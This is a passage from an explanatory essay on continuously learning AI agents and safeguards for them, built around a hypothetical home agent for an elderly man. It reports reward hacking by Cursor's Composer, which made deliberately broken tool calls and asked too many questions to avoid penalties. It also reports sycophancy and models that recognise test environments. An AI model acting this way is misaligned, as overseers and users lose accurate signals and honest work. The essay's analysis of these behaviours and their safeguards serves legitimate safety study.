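With the fifth version, Mistral Large mostly helped carry out the measure and didn't mention the risk of deception or any honest alternative. So a model that gives excellent advice when asked neutrally may give much worse advice to someone who has already decided. The case also resembles that of a home agent because the carer asks the question and would rate the answer, but the patient has to live with the result.

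Sycophancy can be measured without an expert to decide the right answer. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives a model the same conflict twice, told once from each side, and counts the model as morally sycophantic if it tells both people they are not in the wrong. An engineer could test a home agent the same way by having the old man and his grandchild each complain about the television. The researchers sent identical prompts through the chat app and the developer interface, because the two can give different results. A good score through one is therefore weak evidence about the other.

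### A coding agent retrained every five hours

ChatGPT's updates were occasional. Cursor, a company that makes a program for writing software, goes much further towards the continuous learning that Liu and Chen propose. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on live use. ("RL" stands for reinforcement learning.) Each cycle has five steps:

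1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version, over billions of tokens.
2. It converts those responses into reward signals.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Engineers run the new version through test suites to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, they release it, and the cycle begins again.

The whole process takes about five hours, fast enough that the data come from the version being trained or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues warn that with older data, training would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps (proxy optimisation).

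In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. The gains are useful but small, and Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates or margins of error. If 10 in every 100 answers had drawn a dissatisfied message, a relative fall of 3.13 per cent would bring that to about 9.7. The shorter delays may explain some of the fall in dissatisfied messages, since people who wait less probably complain less.

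Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. One involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Composer could avoid a penalty by making a broken call on a task it was likely to fail. Suppose that success gives a reward of 1 and failure −1, and that Composer has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding at a task. An honest attempt is then worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, whereas a broken call removes the example from training and so carries no penalty. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call would now receive −1, making the honest attempt the better choice. Jackson and colleagues explain the fix but not how they discovered the problem.

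In the other failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, which looked polite. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The theory of assistance games recommends asking questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalise asking too many, so the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The engineers noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function, after which the share stabilised.

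A home agent could learn the same evasion. If the old man groans at suggestions but not at questions, it might start asking about his plans for the afternoon and never mention a walk.

### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, because every part of the software that collects and processes feedback can have a flaw. But they argue that it's harder for the model to cheat undetected. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the simulation shows that the score is wrong. Real users are trying to get work done, so an attempt to cheat soon annoys someone and in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

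That conclusion depends on the signal capturing what people want, which is in doubt when a model games the signal.

The argument is still good for many faults in code. Users are unlikely to like a program that crashes, and Cursor receives feedback within an hour of most suggested edits. The argument is weaker for code that runs well but has a security hole. The user keeps the edit, the software records a success, and training makes similar edits more likely.

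Composer's excessive questions are an awkward example for the argument, although the users were real. Jackson and colleagues report that a falling edit rate alerted the engineers, not an outcry from users. Some users may well have taken the questions for conscientiousness. The engineers could see the trend because they were counting edits, which are easy to count. The maker of a home agent would have to decide in advance to count how often it suggests exercise.

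The GPT-4o episode is a clearer exception. The trial users were real and free to complain, but their approval helped get the update released. OpenAI took two days after the full release to recognise a conspicuous fault, and Cursor could release nine versions of Composer in that time. If a fault appeared more slowly and was more pleasant for users, a company updating that quickly could release many more versions before anyone objected to the first.

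Data from real work avoid a problem with artificial environments. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake environment, and then tries tricks to get a better reward. But the test suites that Cursor runs before each release are also artificial, and a model that could recognise them might pass and then behave differently for customers.

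Jackson and colleagues expect Composer to take on longer tasks, so users will give feedback less often, but on a finished result. For a home agent, the equivalent would be feedback on a whole winter's work. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A version that served fewer people would fit them better, but fewer people could notice its faults, and in the old man's flat only one person could.

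### Engagement and satisfaction in recommender systems

Paolo and colleagues consider recommender systems the nearest existing systems to embodied agents. Some evidence from field experiments on recommender systems favours learning from behaviour. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues compared personalised rankings with the same bestseller list for everyone. Personalisation substantially increased consumer surplus, the difference between what goods are worth to buyers and what they pay, but the gains were uneven across consumers.

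Economists usually estimate consumer surplus from what people choose, so the measure is affected by the difficulty of inferring needs from behaviour. The same paper cites theoretical work by Anwar and Hardt, in which a recommender exploits the difference between what tempts users and what serves their long-term interests.

Researchers can look for this gap by recording what people do and also asking them about it. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) did both on MovieLens, a film recommendation website, after giving users new ways to explore the catalogue. One of the new interfaces led people whose earlier viewing had been diverse to log in more often and rate more films, during and after the experiment.

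Satisfaction followed a different pattern. It seemed to depend on users' habits and on how much control they had over exploring, and neither the accuracy nor the diversity of the recommendations was its best predictor. In one group, general satisfaction suffered, although some members said they appreciated the change. A system that learned only from logins and ratings would miss this. However, the survey measured what people thought of a film website, which is little evidence of whether they spent their evenings well.

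People may also accept recommendations that they don't want. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) used two surveys, with 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses, to study this tolerance. One of its hypotheses is that repeated tolerance erodes trust and eventually drives people away. If that is right, a recommender can record a long series of successes just before it loses a user. A viewer can also leave much more easily than the old man, who can't simply stop using his heating.

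Designers can reduce the problem by measuring outcomes as well as preferences. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) describes two experiments that emailed job recommendations to 102,314 job seekers in March 2022 and 150,000 in June 2023. The first compared rankings based on people's preferences, rankings based on their chances of being hired, and combinations of the two. The researchers themselves decided that being hired mattered as well as being interested, and they studied the first experiment's results before designing new algorithms for the second. A home agent that scored comfort and strength separately, and changed only after such a review, would learn more slowly but would be less likely to sacrifice one for the other by accident.

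### Rolling stops

Decisions made by driver-assistance software have physical consequences. In early 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because their "Full Self-Driving" test software could roll through junctions with stop signs on every road at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Many human drivers do the same, but this resemblance alone doesn't show that the software learned the habit from them.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) shows that Tesla designed the rolling stop as a function drivers could enable in their settings. The car rolled through an all-way stop only if it was approaching below 5.6 miles per hour, it detected no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was sufficient, and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Otherwise it came to a complete stop. Because people wrote this rule and the cars did not learn it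 from drivers, the case is not evidence about what cars learn from drivers.

Customer reports can miss risks to other people, as the record of Tesla's rolling-stop function suggests. Tesla introduced the function on 20 October 2020 and decided to disable it on 20 January 2022, after two meetings with the American road-safety regulator. In those fifteen months, Tesla learned of no crashes, injuries, warranty claims or field reports related to it. Drivers had either chosen the setting or left it on, and they benefited from slightly quicker journeys. A pedestrian whom the sensors missed would have borne much of the risk, and pedestrians don't send Tesla feedback. A learning system that treated the lack of reports as approval would have kept the function.

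Tesla removed rolling stops from FSD Beta with a new software version, according to *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*. The repair was simple because the behaviour was a separate function. If the car had learned the behaviour, engineers would have had to retrain the policy or add a rule to override it, and then check that the car still stopped properly elsewhere.

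A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars over the same test software. Fortune (2023) reported that the faults included driving straight from a turn-only lane and, again, failing to stop completely. These are descriptions of the cars' behaviour, which could come from a written rule, a trained network or a sensor error.

### Faults that don't get reported

Tesla's fifteen quiet months point to a general weakness in company records. Before anyone outside the company hears of a fault, someone must notice it, connect it with the product and complain, and the company must then decide to publish it.

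Suppose a home agent leaves the bedrooms cold in 1,000 households and discourages walking in another 1,000. If 90 per cent of the first group complain, the company receives 900 complaints. If only 1 per cent of the second group connect their weak legs with the agent and complain, it receives 10. An engineer who relied on complaints would think the first fault was ninety times as common as the second, although both are equally common and the second is probably worse.

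Nobody can use the failures that OpenAI and Cursor published to estimate how often training on users' reactions goes wrong, because their accounts would omit any faults that the companies repaired quietly or never discovered. Both companies were unusually open about the mistakes they had found and repaired, so their accounts are valuable for explaining how such mistakes arise.

### What home robots learn in 2026

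Bernt Børnich, chief executive of the robot maker 1X, makes a version of Liu and Chen's claim. On an NVIDIA podcast, he said that for robots to be careful around a pet and generally behave as people want, "they have to live and learn among us".

According to 1X's *NEO*, the company's humanoid robot has two cameras and four microphones, responds to gestures and expressions, and retains information about its owner to personalise what it does. 1X also says the robot learns and gains abilities with continued use.

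NEO mainly learns how to do chores. If it doesn't know a task, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee guides the robot remotely. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report from 2026, explains that every such session improves the model NEO runs on. In an interview reported in Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*, Børnich said that an operator can step in when the robot fails on its own, and that the recording then becomes high-quality data for retraining. In January 2026, 1X announced that NEO was starting to learn on its own, using a model that generates a short video of the task and then turns it into movements.

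When an expert guides a robot's arms through folding a towel, that deliberate demonstration is a much clearer signal than a user's groan. But it doesn't show whether an old man would be better off folding the towel himself to keep his hands supple.

Figure, a Californian competitor, recently tested its robot in homes without letting it learn there. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the company used a fixed version of its Helix 2.5 model for each task in 30 unfamiliar homes, where the robot made beds, folded towels and tidied living rooms. By Figure's own count, reported in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the robot completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for a model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour. A robot can therefore learn a good deal about housework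 from people elsewhere, then work in a new home without learning there.

These accounts of NEO and Helix describe updates to the robots' skills and, for NEO, to stored information about its owner. None describes a robot that updates its objectives from household data, so the commercial record doesn't yet test the claim that a robot's values stay aligned because it lives with people. NEO could still drift towards what pleases its owner. Stored experience changed the behaviour of Shao and colleagues' agents without changing their weights, and a robot that remembers which suggestions an old man disliked could stop making them.

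The data will also come from an unusual set of homes. Børnich has spoken of a social contract under which people who buy NEO in 2026 expect to provide data, but SMARTmania reports that owners can refuse and still use the robot. In *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot learning from data in their home. Of the 870 who answered, 48 were happy to let it and 340 called the idea awful. The respondents aren't a fair sample of the public, but if owners divide in a similar way, NEO will learn mostly from the people who mind least about being watched, who may also want different things from a robot than other owners do.

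Some of 1X's privacy measures would make it harder to learn what people need. The company promises to blur people in the expert's view and not to build user profiles from shared data. These protections are sensible when there is a camera in the bedroom. But a blurred recording may not show a wince, and without a record of each person over time, engineers can't tell that someone who walked every day in October hardly walked by March. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) doesn't settle what engineers could see, since it covers the company's website, orders and communications and doesn't mention the robot's recordings.

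1X opened a factory in April 2026 and sent the first robots built there to its own employees. Some American customers were due to get theirs by the end of the year, so a record of even one winter in an ordinary customer's home is unlikely before the spring of 2027.

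## Tests of ways to keep a learning agent aligned

Until home robots have such a record, designers have to judge safeguards from simulations, short laboratory trials and the experience of software companies. Many fixes so far have come after a fault appeared. Cursor corrected its rewards after Composer had exploited them. Williams and colleagues tried safety data and filters, but these often left harmful behaviour in place or moved it elsewhere. Other safeguards are meant to act earlier, on the signal, the objective, the update or the parts of the system that learning can't change.

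### Asking again and measuring outcomes

Suppose the old man tells his agent in October that he wants five walks a week, and in March that he wants one. An agent that keeps only the latest answer will aim for one walk a week. An agent could instead store both answers, show them to him with a record of what it did in between, and let him choose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof supports regular reviews of this kind, but it assumes that the person sees the whole state of the world. The record would show him some of it.

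If his answers feed into the reward, an agent that chooses when to ask could learn to exploit them too, for example by asking after lunch, when he is warm and sleepy. Asking with fixed wording on randomly chosen days would prevent this, as would having his doctor ask. Neither would help with someone like Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories, who would compare his earlier and later answers and prefer the later one.

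Measuring outcomes avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on his opinion. For example, a doctor could count how many times he can stand up from a chair in thirty seconds. Kongsilp's shopping agents learned much better from true outcomes than from users' stated judgments.

But a purchase succeeds or fails within minutes, while leg strength changes over months and for many reasons. By March, some 150 afternoons of suggestions, a cold January and a bout of flu would combine to produce one disappointing result. The count would therefore work better as an alarm than as a reward. If it fell by more than an agreed amount, someone would review the agent. Keeping the count out of training would also stop the agent from raising it in useless ways, such as drilling him in standing up from chairs.

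### Penalising changes in preference

One safeguard is to change the objective that training tries to maximise. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose predicting how a recommender would change its users before its release, then penalising it in training for changes that look unsafe. They train a neural network on records of what a recommender offered users and what those users chose, so that it learns how preferences develop. Engineers then use the network to simulate the same users under a new recommender.

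The new objective scores each chosen item three times:

- by the user's present preferences;
- by the preferences the user had at the start;
- by the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random, which the paper calls natural preference shifts.

For example, let the old man's present self rate another film at 9 and a walk at 3. His October self would have rated them at 1 and 6, and the man he would have become without the agent at 2 and 5. Judged by present preferences alone, the film wins. Judged by all three, the walk wins by 14 to 12. (These ratings are invented.)

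Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. Nearly all users started with preferences near 130 degrees. The researchers designed the simulated users to choose less erratically when their preferences were in certain other regions, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting preferences there. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated users.

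| Recommender | By present preferences (engagement) | By starting preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead was the most engaging of the four, but by their original standards its users got nothing from what they chose. The penalty largely corrected this, but it also reduced engagement by 30 per cent. The paper calls that reduction slight, though a company that sells advertising would probably disagree. The penalised systems were trained to raise the sum, so its large rise shows that the training worked but doesn't show that users were better off.

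Those results assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers trained the recommenders on the learned model instead, the penalised one still scored far higher on the true sum (15.52 against 3.36). The model ranked the two correctly but overestimated the worse one's sum at 7.17, more than double the real figure. An engineer could therefore have used such a model to choose the better of two versions, but might have misjudged whether a single version was safe enough.

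Carroll and colleagues used only simulated users. They acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a recommender would act on its incentive to change people. They also acknowledge that real preferences depend partly on beliefs about the world, which the simulated users lacked.

### Giving no credit for influence

A penalised recommender still gains from making people easier to please, because this raises the first of its three scores. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove that gain. They call part of the world "delicate" if its desired state is hard to specify and deliberate pressure can easily damage it. A person's political beliefs are an example. The agent may affect the delicate part, but it gets no credit for any reward obtained by doing so.

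To do this, the training software changes how it evaluates an action *a*. Ordinarily it estimates

*U*(*a*, *Z*ₐ),

the total reward after *a*, where *Z*ₐ is the way the delicate part develops as a result. A path-specific objective uses

*U*(*a*, *Z*₀)

instead, where *Z*₀ is the way the delicate part would have developed after some default action. Everything else still follows from *a*.

In the paper's example, a robot is racing against a melting ice cream. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the robot can get past by pushing them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. Under the path-specific objective, the software evaluates every plan as if the person stayed on the path, so pushing them gains nothing and the robot takes the long path.

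The agent still adapts to changes that it didn't try to cause. When the researchers gave the robot a 10 per cent chance of a random move at each step, it sometimes barged into the person by accident, and then it took the short path. This flexibility is mostly welcome in a home agent. If an illness leaves the old man fond of his armchair, the agent can make the armchair comfortable. But it would adapt just as readily if it had accidentally caused the fondness itself.

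Accidental influence mattered in a larger test. Farquhar and colleagues reused Krueger and colleagues' simulated news readers and ran each method 100 times. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in readers' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. (Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, moving learners between groups of readers, slowed the drift at first but ended with more of it.) The drift never stopped, because these readers grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests.

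The method therefore protects people only if they are what the paper calls stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm them. A man who lives alone and has few influences besides the agent may not be stable in this sense.

Agents meant to improve people's health raise a further difficulty, because engineers would have to decide whether to treat the old man's strength as delicate. If they don't, the agent can gain from his weakness, since a man who rarely gets up makes fewer demands. If they do, the agent gets no credit for making him stronger either, and a walk that he resents today loses most of its value. Engineers would then have to follow the doctor's advice by adding a separate reward for suggesting walks. Farquhar and colleagues accept that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

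### What would have happened anyway

Both methods compare the person with a hypothetical version of the same person without the agent's influence. Suppose the records from the old man's flat show that he took five walks a week in October and takes two in March. The agent's effect depends on the baseline, and the records can't show which baseline is right. If the baseline is his October self, the agent has reduced his walks by three a week. If winter alone would have reduced them to three, the agent has reduced them by one. If he would otherwise have gone out only once a week, the agent has added one.

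Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose a baseline. Designers can simulate a trusted default policy, write a rule for how the delicate part usually develops, or hold that part fixed. A fixed baseline is the simplest, but it treats every change of mind as a departure from the norm. Carroll and colleagues use a random recommender as the default policy, which is reasonable for films because a random list does little harm. A random policy would be a poor default for a home agent because it would do things like turn up the heating in July and suggest walks at three in the morning.

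Leaving the agent out is a more natural default for a home, but nobody can observe the same man both with and without it. A trial with comparison households would give the average effect, which may differ from the effect on him. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effects their method requires. Designers must add assumptions or work inside a simulation, so the safeguard depends on how accurately they model the person.

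Even with a perfect estimate of how the man would have changed on his own, staying close to that baseline is a poor aim if he would have become lonely and weak. Carroll and colleagues describe their list of safe shifts as cautious and incomplete, and expect the method to penalise some harmless changes.

### Holding updates close to a trusted version

A simpler baseline is the agent's own earlier behaviour. Engineers often train a policy with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy that they trust. The objective is

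average reward − β × *D*(new policy, reference policy),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two policies distribute their choices, and β sets how tightly the reference holds. The best new policy gives each action a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward / β).

Suppose the reference policy suggests a walk on 80 per cent of afternoons and stays silent on the rest, and the reward for silence is now 1 higher than for a suggestion. The new policy suggests a walk on 7 per cent of afternoons with β at 0.25, 60 per cent with β at 1, and 77 per cent with β at 5.

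Whether a tight anchor is good depends on why the reward for staying silent rose. If the old man has only been grumbling, urging him outdoors on 77 per cent of afternoons is close to what his doctor wants. If he has broken his hip, urging him that often is dangerous. The reward is the same in both cases, so no value of β is right for both.

The anchor also has to stay fixed. If each nightly update uses the previous night's policy as its reference, even the tight setting allows steady drift. Each update multiplies the odds that the agent stays silent by exp(0.2), or about 1.22. After 20 nights the odds are 55 times as high, and the agent suggests a walk on 7 per cent of afternoons, the same rate the loose setting would have allowed after one update.

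An average distance can also stay small despite a serious change. Suppose a pan left on the hob accounts for one situation in 1,000, and an update cuts the probability of a warning from 99 to 1 per cent. This adds about 0.0045 to *D*. Reducing walk suggestions from 80 to 60 per cent adds about 0.0105 if they arise in one situation in ten. Losing nearly all the hob warnings adds less than half as much to *D* as a modest change to the walk suggestions, so warnings need separate limits.

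Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, demonstrates both sides of the trade-off in a simulation of controllers steering a body around a dish. Controllers that kept the body near food lasted longer and left more copies, though they had no instruction to seek food. When he swapped the left and right readings of the food sensor, controllers that could no longer adapt steered away from the food, while a population that was still adapting learned the new arrangement. But in an easier version of the dish, adaptation produced a solution he had not intended, a constant backward push that held the body just inside the feeding area without using the sensors. The controllers are far simpler than a home agent, and he did not test the safeguards he proposes for larger systems.

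A sensible compromise is an anchor that only authorised people can change. Daily reactions such as the old man's grumbles would not affect it, but his doctor could change it on the day he broke his hip.

### Release tests, rollback and human approval

Engineers also have to check what each update changed. They can do this by running every version on the same test scenes, as long as they compare it with the first approved version as well as the previous one. If they compare it only with the previous one and accept any drop of up to 1 percentage point, the rate of hob warnings can fall by 20 points over 20 releases even though every release passes the test.

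An agent can pass every test scene and still have faults. If it gives the right warning in all 300 test kitchens, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A slow harm may not appear in any single scene. To catch it, engineers would have to simulate a whole winter with a resident who changes, and they would again depend on a model of how people change. A more ordinary risk is that the tests don't check for the fault, as OpenAI's tests didn't check for sycophancy.

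Rollback restores an earlier version of the software. This was enough to stop GPT-4o's flattery because the flattery came from the model. In the old man's flat, restoring October's agent in March would not reverse the changes in his legs and preferences since then. Engineers would also have to deal with the data collected over the winter. If they trained the next version on the same logs, it would learn again that he dozes at three. If they left the agent's stored memories in place, it might have that information without retraining.

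Feng and colleagues recommend human approval for changes of goal, at least when the risk is high. This works best when a change is obvious, such as removing walking from the list of tasks. A goal can also change through many small adjustments, none of which seems important enough to submit for approval. Designers could handle that by limiting the total change allowed since the last approval. They also have to choose who approves. The old man has the strongest claim to decide, but by March the agent may have influenced his decision. His doctor hasn't lived with the agent, but she shouldn't be able to overrule a competent adult about how he spends his afternoons.

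### Written rules for robots

Rules written in ordinary language can stay outside the part of the system that learns. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind call a set of such rules a constitution. They generated rules from everyday scenes. One model proposed a dangerous addition to a photograph, such as a small child next to the robot, and another drew it in. The first model then wrote safe and unsafe instructions for the scene, and a rule to exclude the unsafe ones. To improve a rule, a model invented a case where the rule failed, amended the rule to cover it, and repeated the process.

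The researchers tested 339 constitutions on ASIMOV, a benchmark that compares a model's judgements with people's on whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. They ran each test twice. In the second run, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to obey its constitution if it had one.

| Constitution | Agreement with people (%) | Agreement after the reversal (%) |
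|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 33.6 |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1 | 65.1 |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8 | 78.9 |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7 | 80.9 |

In normal use, the best of these added only 4 points, and the comparison isn't quite fair. With a constitution, the model had to identify instructions that broke the rules, while without one it had the vaguer task of identifying undesirable instructions.

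The second run is more relevant to a learning agent, because the model in it resembles an agent whose values have drifted while its rules have stayed the same. The rules preserved most of the model's judgement. However, the researchers had explicitly told it to follow them, and an agent changed by a year of updates might interpret its rules differently or give them less weight. The highest-scoring constitution is also too long for most households to check, at about 300,000 characters.

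Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" to deal with this. It would hold the constitution, check every instruction sent to the robot's body, and be inaccessible to the main system. They did not build the full system, but they tested a second model as a checker on seven dangerous driving commands. With a suitable constitution, it caught all seven. The same model also caught all seven without a constitution when its prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and warned it about attempts to trick it. In a live demonstration over a video call, the checker correctly allowed someone to cut a banana and forbade them to cut a hand, but on another occasion it forbade cutting the banana on the grounds that bananas are fragile.

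A checker that judges one instruction at a time suits sudden dangers but can miss harm that builds up through repetition. No sensible rule would forbid dimming the lights at three o'clock or playing a film. The harm to the old man comes from doing both every afternoon for five months, so a rule against it would have to refer to the record of previous days, for instance by requiring a review after two weeks without a walk.

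Robots have used such rules in a more limited way. In *AutoRT* (2024), a large model proposes tasks for real robots and uses a constitution to criticise its proposals, though the system's main purpose was to collect varied training data. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduces a second version of ASIMOV, finds that models still have trouble respecting the limits of a particular robot's body. It also finds that smaller or faster models typically do worse, which is a problem when a robot must decide in time to prevent an injury.

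Google's latest tests concern immediate physical safety. Parada (2026) introduces a benchmark in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that tests whether a robot's planning model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is unsure. The benchmark accompanies a model that plans tasks lasting several minutes. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that this model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and restarted it once the area was clear. They don't give the number or length of the trials. Stopping in time is essential in a home, but everybody shares this need and it doesn't change over a few months.

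### Turning a stated purpose into a drive

Rules mostly say what a robot must not do. Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, use a person's own words to determine what it should pursue. One language model asks the user questions until the user confirms that it has understood the purpose. A second breaks the purpose into missions, which are end states such as "red apple on the right side of the table". A third writes a drive for each mission, a formula that equals zero when the mission is complete and grows as the robot gets further from it. For the red apple, the drive is

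max(0, 0.5 − *x*),

where *x* is the apple's position across the table. The robot then learns for itself which actions reduce its drives.

In the old man's flat, a drive might be max(0, 5 − walks this week). His groans would not change this formula, and anyone could read it and object. But if he broke his hip, the agent would keep urging him to go outdoors until somebody restated the purpose.

The conversation with the user matters most. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues wrote 45 vague requests for three tabletop tasks and compared the system's final descriptions with ideal ones. The descriptions were consistently closer to the ideal when a person answered the system's questions. A picture of the desired result reduced the average number of rounds from 4.5 to 3 but couldn't replace the answers. Even after the conversation, the formulas were wrong in 6 of 15 cases for the hardest task, stacking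 cylinders by size. When the researchers ran the system several times on an unclear purpose, it often produced different formulas. They suggest that the system ask the user more questions when this happens, which would be an easy and useful safeguard.

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues then tested the complete system on a tabletop robot, which had to put a red cylinder in a box and press a button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. In ten runs of 50 trials, the robot consistently succeeded within three or four steps. This shows that a stated purpose can guide a robot's learning. But the purpose stayed the same throughout, and it concerned a cylinder rather than the person who stated it. The researchers leave alignment that develops through prolonged interaction to future work.

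### Two European rules

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn once they are on the market or in use. The duty it sets does not apply yet. When it does, developers will have to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and take suitable measures against any such feedback loops.

The article applies to the loop in which the old man dozes because the agent has dimmed the lights. It applies less well if his preferences have changed, because the new data about him are then accurate. It also sets no baseline for judging influence on a person. An agent that only suggests walks and films may not count as high-risk in the first place.

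Regulation 2023/1230, on machinery, applies from January 2027 and covers machines with wholly or partly "self-evolving" behaviour. Manufacturers must assess the hazards they can foresee from the intended evolution. The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. These are good protections against a robot that learns to swing its arm too widely, but they don't require anyone to check whether the defined task still serves the person the robot works for. A robot could stay within its movement space while bringing an old man everything he asks for all winter, even if this didn't serve his needs.
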